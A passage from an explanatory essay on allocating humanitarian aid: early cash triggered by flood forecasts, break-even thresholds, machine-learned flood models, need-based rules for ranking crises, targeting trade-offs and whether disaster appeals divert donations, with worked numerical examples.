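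| Somebody went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The striking figure on hunger is the least certain, because it comes from a smaller survey in which people recalled the flood five months later. By then, children's meals and life satisfaction no longer differed between the groups, though adults in the households that were paid were eating better.

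The study was not randomised. People with a working bKash account had slightly more schooling and may have been better organised in ways the researchers could not measure, although welfare gains were similar among people with no schooling. A bigger limitation is that the comparison group got no cash from the programme, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The payment may also have worked as a warning, since only 60 percent of the unpaid households said they had received a warning.

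In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned villages during floods in Nepal in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024 to receive the same sum either within days of the flood peak or at least a month after it. Before the second group got its money, the first scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet and 0.10 standard deviations lower on a measure of depression and anxiety. Most of the differences vanished once both groups had the cash. Paying early therefore gave people some weeks of slightly less hunger and distress, with no apparent harm later, but it didn't leave them permanently better off. In Nepal the first payments went out two days after the peak, so the result there is more about prompt relief than preparation.

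The International Rescue Committee (2023) described a randomised trial in north-east Nigeria as the first of its kind in a conflict-affected area. Households that got cash before the flood peak took more precautions and invested more in productive assets than those that got it afterwards. But the later payments arrived about two months behind schedule, so the trial may overstate the advantage of early cash over a well-run relief programme.

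### How sure a forecast has to be

Suppose it costs $20 to help a household before a flood, and the help prevents $60 of loss if the flood comes. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

chance of flood × loss avoided > cost of acting

Dividing both sides by the loss avoided gives the threshold:

chance of flood > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided = $20 ÷ $60 = 1/3

A false alarm wastes $20, while a correct alarm brings a net gain of $40, so the agency breaks even at two false alarms for each correct one. If it acts on 100 warnings that each carry a 50 percent chance of flooding, it spends $2,000 per household and prevents $3,000 of loss. At 25 percent, it spends the same $2,000 to prevent only $1,500. The agency has to measure loss as harm to people, because a rule that counted only the market value of property would favour families who own more.

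The threshold also depends on what the money would otherwise do. In this table, p is the chance of a flood, and each equation gives the point at which acting early just breaks even:

| Assumption | Break-even point | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm wastes the whole $20 | 60p = 20 | 33% |
| Cash sent on a false alarm still does $8 of good | 60p + 8(1 − p) = 20 | 23% |
| The agency could wait and spend $20 after a flood, preventing $30 of loss | 60p − 20 = (30 − 20)p | 40% |
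| The $20 could do $30 of good in another crisis | 60p = 30 | 50% |

Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent on a false alarm still goes to poor people, which is a reason to act on weaker forecasts. Christian and colleagues' results are a reason for more caution, at least where relief would otherwise arrive within a month or so, because a forecast needs to be more certain when early cash has less of an advantage over late cash.

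The rule also explains why Bangladesh had two thresholds. Phoning a household costs far less than paying it, so it makes sense to start phoning on a less certain forecast. When the planners checked past forecasts, they found that both thresholds had been crossed in 40 percent of cases, only the first in 30 percent, and only the second in 30 percent. On those figures, about four in ten early alerts would lead to no payment and, more worryingly, about four in ten payment alerts would come without the extra days to prepare.

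Keeping a programme ready costs money even if no flood comes. Labeille and Kirby report that in Turkana, Kenya, the International Rescue Committee spent six months and roughly $112,000 (about $86 per household) registering 1,300 households and watching forecasts. The forecasts never crossed the threshold, so nobody got any cash.

Such costs affect whether to set up the programme, but not whether to act on a particular forecast, because by then the agency has already paid them. In the example, acting on a 50 percent chance gains $10 per household on average. If such a warning comes once in five years, the gain is $2 per household a year, and a programme that costs more than that to keep ready would lose money. Turkana's costs were much higher. However, the agency may be able to reuse some of the work, and a severe drought could do far more than $60 of harm to a family.

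### Machine-learned forecasts

The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which supplied forecasts for the Bangladesh and Nepal programmes, feeds weather forecasts into a model of how water moves through the landscape. Google's model instead learns from records of many rivers how rainfall and terrain affect flow, and can make forecasts for rivers without gauges. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) reports that the model's five-day forecasts were on average as reliable as existing global same-day estimates, and that its forecasts for Africa were similar in skill to those then available in Europe. By 2026 the model covered more than two billion people in around 150 countries, with forecasts up to seven days ahead, according to Matias and Brandt (2026) in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*.

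The European weather centre ECMWF has since built a competitor to Google's model. The technical paper, *AIFL* (2026), reports that ECMWF's model did at least as well as Google's at 43 percent of more than 1,200 river stations and worse at the rest. ECMWF reported no false alarms for floods up to the size expected once in 50 years, though the model missed some floods, especially the rarest. But when *AIFL* (2026) counted an alarm as correct only if the flood came on the exact day, up to 15 percent of alarms for the more common floods were false.

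A forecasting model with no false alarms may miss too many floods to be the best one for releasing aid. Suppose one model predicts three of ten floods with no false alarms, and another predicts eight but gives six false alarms. With the $20 cost of aid and the $60 loss it prevents, the first model gains 3 × $40, or $120 per household, and the second gains 8 × $40 − 6 × $20, or $200. An agency that wanted to avoid the embarrassment of paying people who weren't flooded would choose the first model, even though it gains less.

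Extreme floods remain hard to predict. *Hapi* (2026) tested a new machine-learned model on American rivers using a score that combines missed floods and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. For floods expected once in 200 years, GloFAS scored 0.23 a day ahead and 0.10 three days ahead. The new model scored higher than GloFAS, but a day ahead both scored lower than a forecast that the river would stay as it was. The test included very few such floods, and the researchers had to estimate the size of a 200-year flood from 44 years of data. The Jamuna thresholds were for much more common floods on a river that is unusually easy to forecast.

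### Cash sent on Google's forecasts

In 2024, GiveDirectly used Google's flood forecasting model in Kogi State, Nigeria. A risk-modelling firm turned the forecasts into flood maps, and the charity paid people once the maps showed at least 20 percent of their community's area flooding. Residents also reported water levels each day, which helped catch early floods that the model alone might have missed.

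According to GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), 38,000 people registered by phone and about 4,600 qualified after checks. About 3,250 of those who qualified got $105 between 29 August and 6 October, at least two weeks before the flood peaked on 21 October. Identity checks delayed payments in two wards, and the other 1,400 people got their money three days after the peak.

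All 53 communities flooded, so none of the money was spent on a false alarm. But GiveDirectly had picked some of the most flood-prone places in the region, where even a crude forecast might have been right. The share of recipients facing food shortages fell from 97 percent before the programme to 7 percent after it. There was no comparison group, and recipients also got a second payment of $210 for recovery, so these figures don't show what the forecast contributed.

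Because the threshold applied to places rather than people, better-off people in a flooded ward got the same cash as poor ones, and poor people who had already moved to higher ground got none, even if the flood destroyed their crops. Registration also required a phone, although staff visited people who had registered but didn't answer calls.

Better evidence may come from Bangladesh. The Xylom reported that GiveDirectly had planned a randomised trial there for 2026, covering more than 100,000 families and using Google's forecasts. Some families would get $85 before a flood, some would get it afterwards, and others only a warning. BIGD, a Bangladeshi research institute, has described a similar design for 8,000 households. The warning-only group should help separate the effect of the money from the effect of the warning, which Pople and colleagues could not do.

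### Crises without a gauge

Only about 20 percent of natural disasters are highly predictable, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*. Google can use Android phones to detect an earthquake as it starts and warn people seconds before the strongest shaking, which may be enough time to get under a table but not to send cash.

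Anticipatory action still receives less than half a percent of humanitarian funding, according to Labeille and Kirby. That would be under $165 million of the $33 billion spent in 2025. In 2024 a group of donors and agencies called for donors to aim for 5 percent, but most have not reached it. Financial Protection Forum's *Ready before the river rises* cites an estimate that even along the Jamuna, where the approach is well established, communities need at least three times the support they get. For 2026, Bangladesh's government arranged flood insurance and a separate fund for smaller floods. The programme covers 100,229 households, with payments tied to agreed triggers. The insurance pays at most $6 million, or about $60 per household.

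Places with good data have an advantage. Pople and colleagues credit the pilot's accurate forecasts to favourable geography and decades of investment in studying Bangladesh's rivers. For the trials in Nepal and Bangladesh, WFP considered only districts that GloFAS covered. ECMWF tested its model mainly in Europe, North America, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Google's forecasts for rivers without gauges could narrow this gap, but an agency needs to know how often forecasts are right to set a sensible threshold, and it can't easily check that where nobody measures the river.

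Forecast-triggered aid is least suited to war, because no instrument measures an approaching offensive as a gauge measures a river, and armed groups can change their plans or block the roads after an agency has set its threshold. Floods in a country at war are a partial exception. allAfrica's *United Kingdom Funding Helps Protect South Sudan From Anticipated Climate Shocks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 WFP announced British funding for early cash and flood warnings in three states of conflict-torn South Sudan. A flood threshold there could release money before the water rises, but it would release none for a family fleeing an attack in the dry season.

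## What a need-based objective would say

A forecast threshold can trigger the release of money for flooding on one river, but a fund deciding whether to spend its next dollar on a flood, a war or a drought needs a way to compare them. Telling the fund to follow need isn't enough, because "need" has several meanings. Anyone who wants software to compare crises has to pick one meaning and write it as a formula.

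### Four rules for three crises

Suppose a fund has $10 million to spend on three invented crises. An earthquake led the news for a week, and donors have already covered nine-tenths of the people it hurt. A war has gone on for years, and aid trucks have to pass many checkpoints. A drought is slowly emptying the granaries of a large region. Aid workers give the fund's manager these estimates for the people nobody has covered yet:

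| | Earthquake | War | Drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| People not yet covered (u) | 50,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Risk of death in the next six months without aid (r) | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Share of that risk that aid removes (a) | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per person (c) | $40 | $300 | $100 |

Aid removes less of the risk in the war because food and medicine don't stop shells. It is cheapest after the earthquake because staff and warehouses are already in place. The manager could rank the crises in four ways:

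- most severe first: r
- largest unmet need: u
- greatest marginal benefit: r × a ÷ c
- benefit weighted towards the worst off: w × r × a ÷ c

The weight w is larger for people who are worse off. This reflects what philosophers call prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A strong weight might rise in proportion to the risk of death, which gives 1 for the earthquake, 2 for the drought and 6 for the war. A mild weight might use the square roots of those numbers.

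| Rule | Earthquake | War | Drought | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death | 1% | 6% | 2% | War |
| People not yet covered | 50,000 | 1 million | 2 million | Drought |
| Deaths averted by the next $1 million | 200 | 80 | 160 | Earthquake |
| The same, with the mild weight | 200 | 196 | 226 | Drought |
| The same, with the strong weight | 200 | 480 | 320 | War |

Each crisis ranks first under at least one rule. Even under the second rule, the ranking depends on how the manager measures unmet need. If she counts the deaths expected without more aid, the war overtakes the drought, with 60,000 deaths to 40,000.

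The UN's severity phases resemble the first rule, which would send all $10 million to the war and avert 800 deaths. Spending everything on the drought would avert 1,600. Under the marginal benefit rule, $2 million covers everyone left after the earthquake and the other $8 million goes to the drought, averting 1,680 deaths in total. If the fund followed the news and gave everything to the earthquake, it would avert only 400, because nobody there would need this aid after the first $2 million.

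In this example, putting the most severe crisis first saves 880 fewer lives than the best use of the money would. There is still a case for it, because a rule that always starts with the lives that cost least to save would leave people in besieged towns until last. That rule would also let an army drive aid away from its enemies by making delivery more expensive.

The strong weight is harder to defend here because it treats averting one death in the war as equal to averting six after the earthquake, although each person saved benefits equally. Weights make more sense for aid that improves lives without saving them, since $50 does more for somebody who has nothing than for somebody who has a little.

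Estimating marginal benefit also requires the most data. It takes three estimates, compared with one for severity, and the share of the risk that aid removes is often a guess. If aid in the war removed 80 percent of the risk instead of 40, its marginal benefit would equal that of aid in the drought. The prompt that removed language models' preference for a single child included none of these estimates.

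### When the poorest gain least

The people in the worst condition are not always those whom aid helps most. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) measured how far these two groups differ in rural western Kenya. GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, had given about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The researchers could estimate the effect of the cash because some of the 4,749 eligible households they analysed were in villages that got none.

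They trained a model on 16 facts about each household, such as its size and whether it included an elderly person. The model predicted how poor each household would be without the cash and how much it would gain from it. The researchers then compared the half of the households that looked most deprived with the half that looked likely to gain most. (A household could be in both.)

Without the cash, people in the deprived half consumed 45 percent less than people in the high-gain half. But the cash raised household consumption by 64 percent more in the high-gain half. To weigh one against the other, economists use a curve, W, that converts consumption into welfare:

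gain in welfare = W(y + Δ) − W(y) ≈ W′(y) × Δ

Here y is what a person would consume without aid, Δ is what aid adds, and W′(y) is the value of a small extra amount of consumption. That value falls as y rises, so it works like the weight w.

By these averages, the deprived half is the better choice if a dollar is worth at least 1.64 times as much to people there. A common assumption is that a dollar is worth twice as much to somebody who has half as much. A dollar would then be worth about 1.8 times as much to the deprived half, slightly above that threshold.

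The researchers used a different curve, predicted results for each household, and found a stronger case against focusing on the poorest. They expressed a planner's dislike of inequality as a dislike of risk, since the same curve can describe both. Someone who doesn't mind risk would exchange an even chance of $100 or nothing for a certain $50. When the outcome is consumption, the planner should prefer targeting the deprived half only if she would accept about $36 or less in place of that gamble. The risk aversion that other researchers measured in Nairobi implies a figure of about $49.

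The final version of Haushofer and colleagues' paper, from 2025, concluded that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive". The rough calculation with averages suggests that the planner's preference for redistribution need not be so extreme, though it ignores the differences within each half.

Household size was by far the best predictor of gains. Larger households gained more, perhaps because they could spare somebody to try a risky business. Households headed by widows, and those with few adults of working age, tended to gain less. Choosing recipients by expected gain would therefore pass over many of the people a charity would most like to help. Haushofer and colleagues acknowledge that this could deepen inequality and suggest the poorest may need longer or different support.

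It is unclear how far the Kenyan result applies to emergencies. The grants were one-off payments in a peaceful area during a period of growth, and many of the gains came from things like investment. On an index of food security, based on questions about problems such as skipped meals, the deprived half gained as much as the high-gain half. Because every household got the same sum regardless of its size, the researchers prefer a measure of total household food consumption, on which the high-gain half gained about twice as much. But an agency trying to prevent hunger cares a great deal about skipped meals, so targeting the most deprived and targeting those who would gain most may conflict less in a famine than in a programme meant to raise incomes.

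Estimating who will gain is also difficult. The researchers repeated the exercise with ordinary regression, which planners often use to identify the poor. The households it selected gained 20 percent less than those selected by the main model, and its predictions of their gains were more than twice the actual figures. A charity could easily mistake such a prediction for a finding. Training any of these models also requires a large experiment, which is rarely possible in a war.

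### Better predictions or more payments

A programme that aims to help the worst off can spend its next dollar on finding them more accurately or on reaching more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with what they call the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = extra worst-off people found by expanding the programme ÷ extra found by improving its predictions

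If the ratio is 2, expanding the programme is better value as long as it costs less than twice as much as improving the predictions.

They give a formula for the share of the worst-off that a programme finds, assuming that hardship and the errors in predicting it follow bell curves. The share depends on how many people the programme can reach, how many it is trying to find, and R², the share of the variation in hardship that the predictions explain. Togo's rural cash programme had money for 29 percent of people, and its phone model had a correlation of 0.41 with the poverty test, so R² was about 0.17. If the aim is to find the poorest 29 percent, the formula gives 47 percent of them found, which matches the evaluation.

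For every 1,000 applicants, the formula then gives:

| | Payments | Number found of the poorest 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model as it was | 290 | 136 |
| Better model (R² of 0.27) | 290 | 152 |
| Same model, 100 more payments | 390 | 170 |

Paying 100 more recipients reaches 34 more of the poorest households, about 2.1 times as many as the 16 added by using the better model. Each recipient cost about $71 over five months, so the extra payments would cost $7,100. The better model would be better value only if the improvement cost less than about $3,400, or $3.40 per applicant.

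This calculation leaves out the benefit of paying poor households just above the cut-off, so it understates the case for more payments. But it also assumes that the programme can find more money. With a fixed budget, adding 100 recipients would cut every payment by about a quarter.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that for small, equal improvements the ratio is above 1 in the range where most programmes operate. This is true, for instance, when predictions explain between 15 and 85 percent of the variation, the group the programme is trying to find makes up between 3 and 50 percent of the population, and the programme can reach no more people than that group contains. Better prediction is worth most when existing predictions explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and the programme has just enough places for the group.

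A model was tested on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, where about 15 percent of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. It had an R² of 0.15. An employment office that used it to select 10 percent of jobseekers for extra attention would find 28 percent of the long-term unemployed. Selecting 25 percent would find 56 percent, and finding three-quarters would require selecting about 40 percent. Using a much simpler model that fits on a sheet of paper reduced the share found by only 1 to 8 percent.

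This is a reason for aid agencies not to spend heavily on refining a model that already works moderately well, but it is not a reason to cut surveys. Predictions may explain almost nothing in a district with no recent data, and the first bit of information is most valuable there, as long as the agency can already reach a fair number of people.

### If the vivid appeal raises more

All four rules assume that the manager already has the money. A charity or a crowdfunding site has to raise it, and a moving appeal may raise far more than a dull one. Suppose that a site has a single slot on its front page and two appeals to choose from:

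| | Vivid appeal | Dull appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $10 | $2 |
| Benefit per dollar | 1 | 4 |
| Total benefit if all the money is new | 10 | 8 |
| Total benefit if 40% comes from causes worth 2 per dollar | 10 − (4 × 2) = 2 | 8 − (0.8 × 2) = 6.4 |

If all the money is new, the vivid appeal wins by 10 to 8, even though each dollar does a quarter as much good. A site that ranked appeals only by need would then do less good than one that considered what they raise. But if donors take 40 percent of each gift from other causes, the vivid appeal loses by 2 to 6.4, because it pulls much more money away from those causes. In general:

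net benefit = money raised × (benefit per dollar − share diverted × benefit per dollar of the causes that lose it)

With these numbers, the two appeals do equal good when donors divert 12.5 percent of each gift. The value of the other causes matters as much as the share diverted. If those causes did 0.5 units of good per dollar, the vivid appeal would do more good unless donors diverted at least half of each gift.

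This formula is a better objective for a fundraising page than need or popularity alone. Engagement-based ranking roughly captures the first factor and leaves out everything in the brackets. The site would have to update the benefit per dollar as money came in, because for the invented earthquake that benefit would fall to zero after the first $2 million.

### Whether disasters bring in new money

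The argument for vivid appeals therefore depends on how much of the money they raise is new. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) studied 327 deadly tornadoes in the United States between 2002 and 2017. Tornadoes are local and hard to predict, so the researchers could compare giving in the same places in years with and without a deadly tornado nearby. They used tax records, which show what people deducted for gifts to any registered charity.

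People in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path gave about $2.2 million more in total for each additional death, with a margin of error from almost nothing to over $4 million. The number of deaths is partly a proxy for overall devastation, since each additional death came with about $18.5 million more in property damage. Because total giving rose, donors were not only moving money between charities.

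Despite the increase, donors could have diverted some money from other causes, for example by giving $3 million to tornado victims and cutting $800,000 from something else. The researchers checked for this and found no drop in income at charities based where these donors lived. In an earlier draft, Deryugina and Marx put an upper limit of 16 percent on diversion from such charities.

Sixteen percent is well below 40 but above the 12.5 percent at which the two invented appeals do equal good, so the dull appeal would do more good, by about 7.4 to 6.8. The tests also could not detect losses at charities in other states. If people in Missouri gave less to famine relief after a tornado, a charity based in New York would probably have lost the money. The records cover only people who itemise their deductions. These people give about 84 percent of the money that individuals donate but make up only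 30 percent of households, and poorer donors may be less able to increase their giving.

In Britain, the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC) runs joint appeals on national television and radio for thirteen large aid charities. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) tracks donations around six of these appeals, using the accounts of 107,559 donors who gave to more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In the five weeks after an appeal began, weekly gifts to the DEC and its members were nearly five times their usual level.

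Gifts to all other charities also rose, by 10 percent, then fell below normal in the following weeks. Over 20 weeks the rise and fall roughly cancelled out, and total giving was up by almost 7 percent. Donors seem to have brought forward gifts to other charities that they would have made anyway. Looking at only the first or second month would therefore give a misleading picture of how disaster appeals affect other charities.

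Over 20 weeks, donations to other charities fell by an estimated 0.8 percent, which the researchers treat as zero. They calculated that a fall of 4.5 percent would have meant that all the disaster money came from other charities, so the estimate, taken at face value, implies that about 18 percent did. The true figure could be zero, but the study can't show that diversion is low enough for the vivid appeal to be the better choice. Gifts to health charities, though, were 5 percent below normal over the period. The donors studied were also unusually generous, with over half in the top tenth of British givers.

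The final version of the study (Scharf and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that gifts to the appeal charities did not fall later. So there is little sign that people who give to one emergency then refuse the same agencies' next request.

Other money may be easier to divert. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues report in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that after foreign disasters, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent over six weeks while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. Whether that counts against disaster appeals depends on how much good the political donations would have done. A German experiment in Adena and Hager's *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* (2024) is closer to the case of a social media feed. They randomly assigned almost 8,000 postal areas to see Save the Children's fundraising videos on Facebook or not. The videos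 raised more money for the charity, but according to Deryugina and Marx's draft, an earlier version of the study found some diversion from related causes, of marginal statistical significance.

Laboratory experiments often find that promoting one charity reduces gifts to another, but dividing a few dollars from a researcher is quite different from deciding what to give over a year. On the whole, major disasters seem to bring in mostly new money, and 40 percent looks too high for them. But competition between two appeals on the same page could be much more like the laboratory experiments than like giving after a tornado. A site could measure this competition by randomly varying which appeal people see and tracking all their gifts for several months.

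### Splitting the gift

A donor can give to both a vivid case and a neglected one. Caviola and Greene (2023) tested donation bundling, in which donors can divide a gift between a charity they love and one that experts consider highly effective.

Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023) reports that only 18 percent of participants picked the effective charity when they had to choose between it and their favourite. When they could also split the gift equally, most did, and the effective charity received 76 percent more. If everyone gave the same amount, its share would have risen from $18 in every $100 to about $32. In a second study, people found a bundle that included their favourite more appealing if the other charity was effective than if it was merely popular. They apparently cared about effectiveness, but not enough to give up their favourite.

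In the example with one slot, suppose the site lets donors to the vivid appeal split their gifts equally between the two causes, and half accept. The vivid cause then gets $7.50 and the dull one $2.50, for a total benefit of 17.5. Either appeal alone would produce much less benefit. If every donor accepted the split, it would still produce more benefit than the vivid appeal alone, as long as total gifts stayed above $4.

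Caviola and Greene built a website around the idea. The site adds between 9 and 90 percent to a gift if the donor sends at least a tenth of it to a recommended charity, and the rate rises with that share, according to *Giving Multiplier*, an encyclopedia entry about the site. About a third of donors were willing to pay into the fund that supplies the extra money. Arguments for effective charities had barely changed most people's behaviour in earlier studies, according to *Giving Multiplier after 14 months*, a report on the site's early results. The site therefore works openly with donors' preferences instead of trying to replace them.

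However, people who pay into a matching fund care about effectiveness, and some would otherwise have given the same money directly to an effective charity. A fair test of the fund would subtract the gifts they would have made anyway.

Bundling also takes money from the favourite, which receives $68 instead of $82 in the first study's example. That is welcome if the favourite is a well-funded earthquake appeal, but not if it is the best use of the money, so somebody still has to judge which causes deserve the other half. The studies used people's favourite charities, to which they may have had long attachments, so they don't show whether somebody who has just seen a child in the rubble would agree to send half the gift to a drought elsewhere. An aid charity could easily test this.

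### Donors who want to choose for themselves

Private donors may give their money to whomever they like, and it is not a mistake to help a cousin whose house has burned down before a stranger who is worse off. A government or a pooled fund is in a different position because it has no personal ties to the people it helps and has usually promised to be impartial.

But a donor's right to choose doesn't settle which appeals a website should show first. *New research could help nonprofits attract millions of online donors*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that researchers tried different donation screens on more than two million PayPal users and found that small changes had large effects on whether people gave and how much. Some appeal has to come first, and whichever does will probably get more money. Ordering appeals by expected clicks influences donors just as much as ordering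 them by need.

The objection is stronger against a site that hides appeals or doesn't explain its ranking. As the three invented crises show, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much weight to give the worst off. A company has no special authority to decide that for millions of donors. The company could publish its formula and let each donor change the weight, much as one experiment let users of X set the values that ranked their feeds. Donors who came to help a particular family could ignore the ranking.

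### Cheating on the figures

When money is allocated by a measure of need, people have a reason to influence that measure. An agency might overstate how many people are hungry, and a government might understate the number to avoid embarrassment. Any family that knew GiveDirectly paid only households with thatched roofs had a reason to put off buying a metal one.

Some of the four rules are easier to exploit than others. An agency that exaggerates the risk of death by 20 percent raises its severity score by 20 percent. If it also understates its costs by 20 percent, its marginal benefit rises by 50 percent, because 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5. If aid is ranked by unmet need, an agency can instead gain by counting more people as needing help or by leaving out aid that others have already promised.

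Audits can help if they make cheating unprofitable:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose an agency can gain $500,000 by inflating its figures. If auditors would catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to deter this, which few agencies could pay. If they would catch it half the time, a penalty above $1 million is enough. The penalty must also fall on the agency and not on the district, since cutting off food would punish people who had no part in the lie. A fund could, for example, transfer the work to another organisation.

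It also helps to use facts that outsiders can check. Haushofer and colleagues point out that claims about consumption are hard to verify, while a surveyor can see a roof or measure a child's arm. But facts that are easy to check, such as the state of a roof, can also be easy to change, and they are usually a less accurate guide to hardship. A fund could reduce the problem by using several measures from organisations that don't receive the money, and by changing some of the measures from year to year.

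Attention is still not a safer guide than need figures, because people can manipulate it too, as families in Gaza tried to do by asking viewers for long comments. A manipulated need figure is at least a claim that somebody can check. Even if all of a video's million views are genuine, they don't show who is hungriest.

### When a vivid case is also an urgent one

Earthquakes get attention partly because they are sudden, and sudden disasters often leave little time to act. Someone under a collapsed building may have only days to live, while a family in a drought may manage for another month. Ignoring salience completely could therefore mean ignoring a useful sign of urgency.

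A need-based formula can include urgency by comparing the benefit of spending a dollar now with the benefit of spending it later. Suppose that $1 million is available today and another $1 million next week. In the earthquake, the first $1 million averts 200 deaths if it arrives today but only 20 if it arrives next week. In the drought, it averts 160 deaths if it arrives today and 150 if it arrives next week. Helping the earthquake first averts 200 + 150 = 350 deaths, and helping the drought first averts 160 + 20 = 180. The earthquake should come first here even if the drought is much larger, and it would still come first if aid sent today averted somewhat fewer deaths in the earthquake than in the drought.

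News coverage is a poor substitute for such estimates, because slow crises have deadlines too. A farmer who eats the seed grain this month can't plant next month, and the news is unlikely to cover it. The benefit of aid could therefore fall faster with delay in a severe drought than after an earthquake whose survivors are already in shelters.

Fundraisers also have a practical reason to consider salience. In the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith, one of the researchers behind the British study, explains that the DEC launches an appeal when a disaster is serious enough and "likely to give rise to a positive donation response". A national appeal that nobody answers wastes airtime and may make broadcasters less willing to run the next one. But requiring a likely donation response can leave a serious crisis without an appeal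 because the public doesn't know about it.

Donations prompted by pictures of a disaster may arrive too late to meet its most urgent needs. GiveDirectly's response in Jamaica was quick, but it still took two weeks, which is too long for anyone trapped under rubble. Money given before the disaster to a fund that can release it the same day is much more likely to pay for a rescue.
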